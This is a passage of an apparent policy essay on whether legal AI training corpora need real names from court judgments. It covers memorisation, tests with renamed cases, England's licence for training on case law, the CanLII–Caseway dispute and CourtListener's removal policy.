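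1 − 0.98^3 ≈ 6%

of the time. A newspaper that tells the story in other words also gives the model another chance at the name, because the method chooses tokens by the words before them.

Legal datasets often reflect their country's rules on naming people in court records. *CourtPressGER* (2025), a German dataset for summarising rulings, needed no filter for personal names because the courts had already removed them. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes a Turkish training corpus with about 3.5 billion tokens from the Court of Cassation and the Council of State, roughly 3% of the whole. Its safety filter screens web pages by address, so it can exclude a site but can't separate sensitive pages from harmless ones on the same site. A developer who combines judgments from many countries will therefore expose American witnesses while protecting German witnesses in similar cases.

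### Does a legal model need real names?

If a model needs real names to reason about law, replacing them would make its reasoning much worse. Arvin (2025) tested something close to this in *Identifying Legal Holdings with LLMs*, using CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 questions made from American judgments. Each question shows a passage that cites another case, with the summary of that case's holding (the rule it established or applied) removed. The model picks the right summary from five.

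OpenAI's GPT-4o had a macro F1 score (the average of the F1 scores for the five answer positions) of 0.744, where 1 is perfect. But the judgments are public, so GPT-4o may have been trained on them and memorized the answers. Arvin therefore had a smaller model rewrite each passage with invented case names and citations, keeping the facts and legal argument the same. This changed about 10% of a typical passage. GPT-4o's score fell only to 0.728, and it gave the same answer as before to 88% of the questions.

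Arvin says this isn't conclusive but gives some confidence that the results don't come from memorization. That seems right, because the score should have fallen much further if the model had been looking up answers by case name, though it could still recognise a passage from the 90% that stayed the same. Some answers may also have changed for reasons other than the new names. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked GPT-4o each question 20 times with its randomness set to zero, and it gave conflicting answers to 43% of the questions. Their questions were much harder than Arvin's, because each came from an appeal on which the judges had disagreed.

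They had also changed the names of people and companies, since the models had almost certainly seen the original cases. GPT-4o then picked the winning side 54% of the time, Claude 3.5 53% and Gemini 1.5 46%. Guessing would give 50%, and models that recognised the cases would have done much better. These models are now several generations old, but the result suggests that changing names and summarising the facts can stop a model from recalling how a case ended.

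Both studies removed names from the questions, but the models had already trained on judgments full of names. A direct test would train two models on the same judgments, one with the real names and one without, and compare their legal reasoning. Until someone does that, the evidence supports only the claim that a model can apply a rule without knowing who the parties were.

Names in a judgment serve different purposes. Lawyers use *Corven*, the name in the title, to find the case, and the judges' names show who made the law. The mother's and the teacher's names serve neither purpose, and the holding reads the same if the judgment calls them "the mother" and "a teacher". A corpus builder could keep the judges' names and the names in case titles, and replace the rest.

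Current software anonymizes court records only roughly. In *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), researchers used a version of Google's open Gemma 4 model to anonymize 96,032 paragraphs from briefs and other public documents, and checked 50 by hand. Of the replacements they checked, 67% were right, 28% removed the names of judges or organisations that didn't identify anybody, and 5% removed things like case numbers. They found no personal details in the 25 paragraphs the model had left unchanged, but the sample was so small that up to about 11% of such paragraphs could still contain some. Excessive removal is a nuisance in a database that lawyers read, but it matters less in a training corpus because a model trained on it can learn who the judges are from other pages.

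For *Corven*, the best form is probably a single copy of the judgment, without the filings. It would keep the real title and the judges' names and replace all other names with roles. The stepfather's surname would remain, and anyone who knows the family would recognise them. If the title alone would identify the child, the builder could use the docket number instead. A research tool can then look up the court's current version whenever a lawyer needs the full text.

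### England's licence for computational analysis

Courts and legal databases can also influence what goes into a corpus by controlling bulk access. In England and Wales, the National Archives publishes judgments on its Find Case Law website. Its *Open Justice Licence v1.0* lets anyone copy and republish them, even commercially, as long as they take down any judgment the court withdraws. The licence excludes "computational analysis", which according to the National Archives' *When you need permission* includes training AI on the judgments. That requires a separate licence, which is free to apply for.

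The National Archives' *What you need to apply for a licence* lists the form's 29 questions. Applicants must say, for example, whether their analysis will focus on specific individuals and whether they will anonymize people first. They must also accept nine principles and describe the risks they see under each. They have to consider how to prevent jigsaw identification, and they may not let search engines index the text. The stated reason for the indexing rule is that "publicly available" information is different from "readily available" information, which is the same idea as practical obscurity.

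The National Archives rarely refuses a case law licence. Its *Find case law licenses*, a reply to a freedom of information request, reports 34 ordinary licences, six for higher-risk research and development, and one refusal. The holders include universities, barristers, publishers and AI companies. One holder, Liga Zakon, planned a product that would show users when the same person appears in different rulings. That resembles the compiled rap sheet that the US Supreme Court wanted to keep out of circulation in 1989, although Liga Zakon's version would contain only public judgments.

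Enforcement is light too. When asked how it checks compliance, the National Archives described a list of expiry dates and an email list for telling licence holders when a court has taken down a judgment, but did not mention inspections. The email list is still useful, because a licence holder who gets the email can delete the judgment from its corpus before training another model.

The licence also does little to restrict a developer who never applies for it. It covers copyright and database rights, and the Open Justice Licence expressly preserves fair dealing, fair use and other exceptions. An American company could copy the judgments from another website and argue in an American court that training on them is fair use.

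### A dispute over court lists

Removing access to court records can also do harm. Courtsdesk, a British company, gave journalists a searchable service built on data from the criminal courts. The courts service told it to stop in November 2025, and the government's demand that it delete its archive caused a political row in February 2026. In Parallel Parliament's *Law Reporting* (2026), the minister Sarah Sackman says that Courtsdesk had passed court data to another company without permission. The government told the Commons that the data could include the addresses and birth dates of defendants and victims.

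The company's supporters answered that reporters depended on the service. According to Westminster Brief's *Court Reporting Data*, a speaker in the Lords cited reports that about 1,500 journalists had used it, including for work on grooming gangs. The speaker also said that the ministry's own data protection officer had found no basis for reporting a breach to the regulator. Courtsdesk's founder told Legal Cheek, in *Blow for open justice* (2026), that 1.6 million criminal hearings had gone ahead without advance notice to the press. Sackman said on February 27 that nobody had deleted the archive, and that Courtsdesk had agreed not to keep court data for more than six months.

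Both sides had a reasonable concern. Victims' addresses should not be on an AI company's computers, and reporters need notice of hearings to attend them. A contract that let Courtsdesk publish the lists but kept victims' details out of the data would have addressed both concerns.

### CanLII and Caseway

Lachance and Chisling (2017) explain in *When are public documents too public?* that CanLII keeps decisions out of search engines on advice from the Canadian Judicial Council. Scholars Portal's *Canadian Legal Information Institute CanLII* summarises CanLII's terms, which also forbid indexing that its robots.txt file doesn't authorise and any bulk downloading without written consent, even by people hired to click on each document. Keeping decisions out of search engines doesn't remove the personal information in them. A commenter on Slaw's *Should Search Engines Index Court Decisions?* (2015)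 reported still finding children's full names and birth dates in family decisions.

In November 2024 CanLII, a free legal database, sued Caseway, a Vancouver company with a legal research chatbot, alleging that it had copied 3.5 million records, more than 120 gigabytes of data, according to Zhang and Wang in *CanLII and Caseway Reportedly Settle AI Copyright Dispute*. Caseway's co-founder, Alistair Vigier, replied in Law360's *CanLII sues AI-based legal research platform for alleged data scraping* that the company used only original court text from public sources. The two sides settled on confidential terms in March 2026, according to BetaKit's *Online legal database CanLII and AI startup Caseway settle copyright dispute*, so no court ruled on whether a free database can stop an AI company from copying judgments.

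A victory for CanLII would have done little for the people named in the judgments, because its claim was about copyright and terms of use. A database that wins such a case can still license the same text, names included, to another company. AustLII, which publishes Australian law for free, has a policy more directly tied to privacy. It blocks all automated access for AI, partly so that it can still comply when a court orders it to take down or anonymize a judgment.

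### Blocked from Google, open to agents

CourtListener makes the opposite choice about bulk access. Free Law Project's *CourtListener.com Content Removal Policy*, last changed in July 2026, offers to block search engines from a page on request but rules out removing a public document without a court order. If an order requires redaction, staff generally replace the names with initials or black boxes and add a note at the top.

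Free Law Project says it doesn't want to act as an extra-judicial body that decides which records to remove. Its *Respecting Privacy While Providing Hundreds of Thousands of Public Documents* (2012) describes many removal requests as coming from people who are merely embarrassed by their past. In 2020 a federal court in New York ordered Free Law Project to remove a docket that had been public for years, and told Google and other search engines to drop the case. Carver's *Victory for Public Access to Court Documents* (2020) reports that the court unsealed the case after Free Law Project and others objected on First Amendment grounds.

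Free Law Project treats sealed filings more flexibly. They sometimes reach the RECAP Archive because a lawyer forgot to mark them as sealed. Free Law Project generally removes them once it sees the sealing order or confirms that they are no longer on PACER, but it may keep a document that has already been in the news.

Blocking search engines was a sensible compromise when nearly everyone searched through Google. But besides the bulk downloads, Free Law Project's *Legal APIs and Data* now lists a server that lets Claude, ChatGPT and other assistants query the collection directly. In August 2026, CourtListener became available inside one of Google's products for lawyers, according to Free Law Project's *The Power of CourtListener Now Integrates With Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise* (2026). The removal policy works through tags that tell search engines to skip a web page. It doesn't mention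 downloads or AI assistants, and a document that stays in the database presumably stays available to both. Even if the teacher in *Corven* got the page out of Google's results, someone might still find it by asking an assistant with access to CourtListener. Free Law Project could fix much of this by leaving blocked documents out of its bulk files and searches by personal name.

### "The record is public, so training on it harms nobody"

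Developers who train on court records can defend themselves with a short argument:

1. The record is public, so anyone may read it.
2. Someone whose information is already open to everyone has no privacy left to lose.
3. A model that trains on the record does no more than read it.
4. Training on the record therefore harms nobody.

Court records are often open to anyone, but "public" covers very different situations. People may be allowed to read a file under a publication ban but not to publish it. A sealed exhibit can be online by mistake. In Sweden, anyone can request copies of court decisions that place people in compulsory care for drug or alcohol abuse. These decisions contain names and identity numbers. *Transforming Sensitive Documents into Quantitative Data* used 10,842 of them, obtained directly from the courts, and anonymized the text before analysis even though the names were legally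 accessible.

The claim that public information has no privacy left to lose is the weakest part of the argument. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity explains why. On her account, privacy depends on whether information is shared in a way that fits the setting it came from. This fit depends on who shares the information, who receives it, whom it is about, what it concerns and the terms on which it is shared. T. told a doctor how his arm broke so that the doctor could treat him. The doctor told a jury so that it could decide a case, and the court published its reasons so that people could check them. A chatbot that tells a classmate's parent about the injury ten years later serves none of these purposes.

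The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada has reached similar results without using the theory. It accepted a legal database's use of a decision because the company was making the law easier for lawyers to find. In the Globe24h case, it found that the website had added no new personal information but had significantly increased people's exposure by letting search engines find decisions by name.

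A defender of open justice can reply that the courts' own norm is publication to the whole world. Nobody has to give a reason for reading a judgment, and a rule that allows only approved purposes would let officials choose their critics. Restrictions can also hurt the people they are meant to help. A lack of information already puts refugees at a disadvantage, and Khan and Rehaag (2022), in *Promoting Privacy, Fairness, and the Open Court Principle*, want limits on access in refugee cases that don't make it worse. Even privacy research uses court records. *GoldCoin* (2024), which tried to teach contextual integrity to language models, took its examples from American court cases.

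These are strong reasons to let people read judgments and to train models on the law in them, but weaker reasons to train on the teacher's name. Some research does need names, for instance to trace a police officer or an expert witness through many trials, but researchers can do that with a database, without training a public chatbot on everyone's names.

Comparing training with reading is roughly fair for most witnesses, because a model rarely memorizes a name from a single judgment. The comparison fails for people in widely reported cases, and for a corpus builder who offers the text for download. The argument is nearly right that the neighbour in an obscure custody dispute is safe, but she is safe because the model probably won't memorize her name, not because her name was already public.

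### Who can still search for names

Restrictions may also mean that only people who can pay can search for names. Vigier argues in Practice Source's *Alistair Vigier, the CEO of Caseway Defends His Company* that nobody should lock legal data behind paywalls or limit it to people with institutional ties. He runs a subscription business, but his concern is reasonable. LexisNexis appears three times among England's licence holders, and another holder, Doorda, links court cases to companies for compliance checks. CourtListener gives everyone limited access through its programming interface and gives paying members more, according to Free Law Project's *Double API Access to CourtListener* (2026). A tenant who wants to know how often a large landlord has been sued may have only a free chatbot, even though the landlord can buy a background check on the tenant.

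This is a good objection to restricting search, but a weak one to removing names from training data. A model's information about a private person is patchy and sometimes false, so the tenant could trust little of it. Free access to the courts' own records would help more. Hoadley, Conroy and Nemsic (2023), in *Mission Possible! Free Access to Case Law and The National Archives*, argue that the state should guarantee and pay for access to the law, and that Find Case Law doesn't yet hold everything it should. A free official search could list cases by party, as the clerk's index at the courthouse did, so that the tenant could look up the landlord but nobody could use it to look up the teacher.
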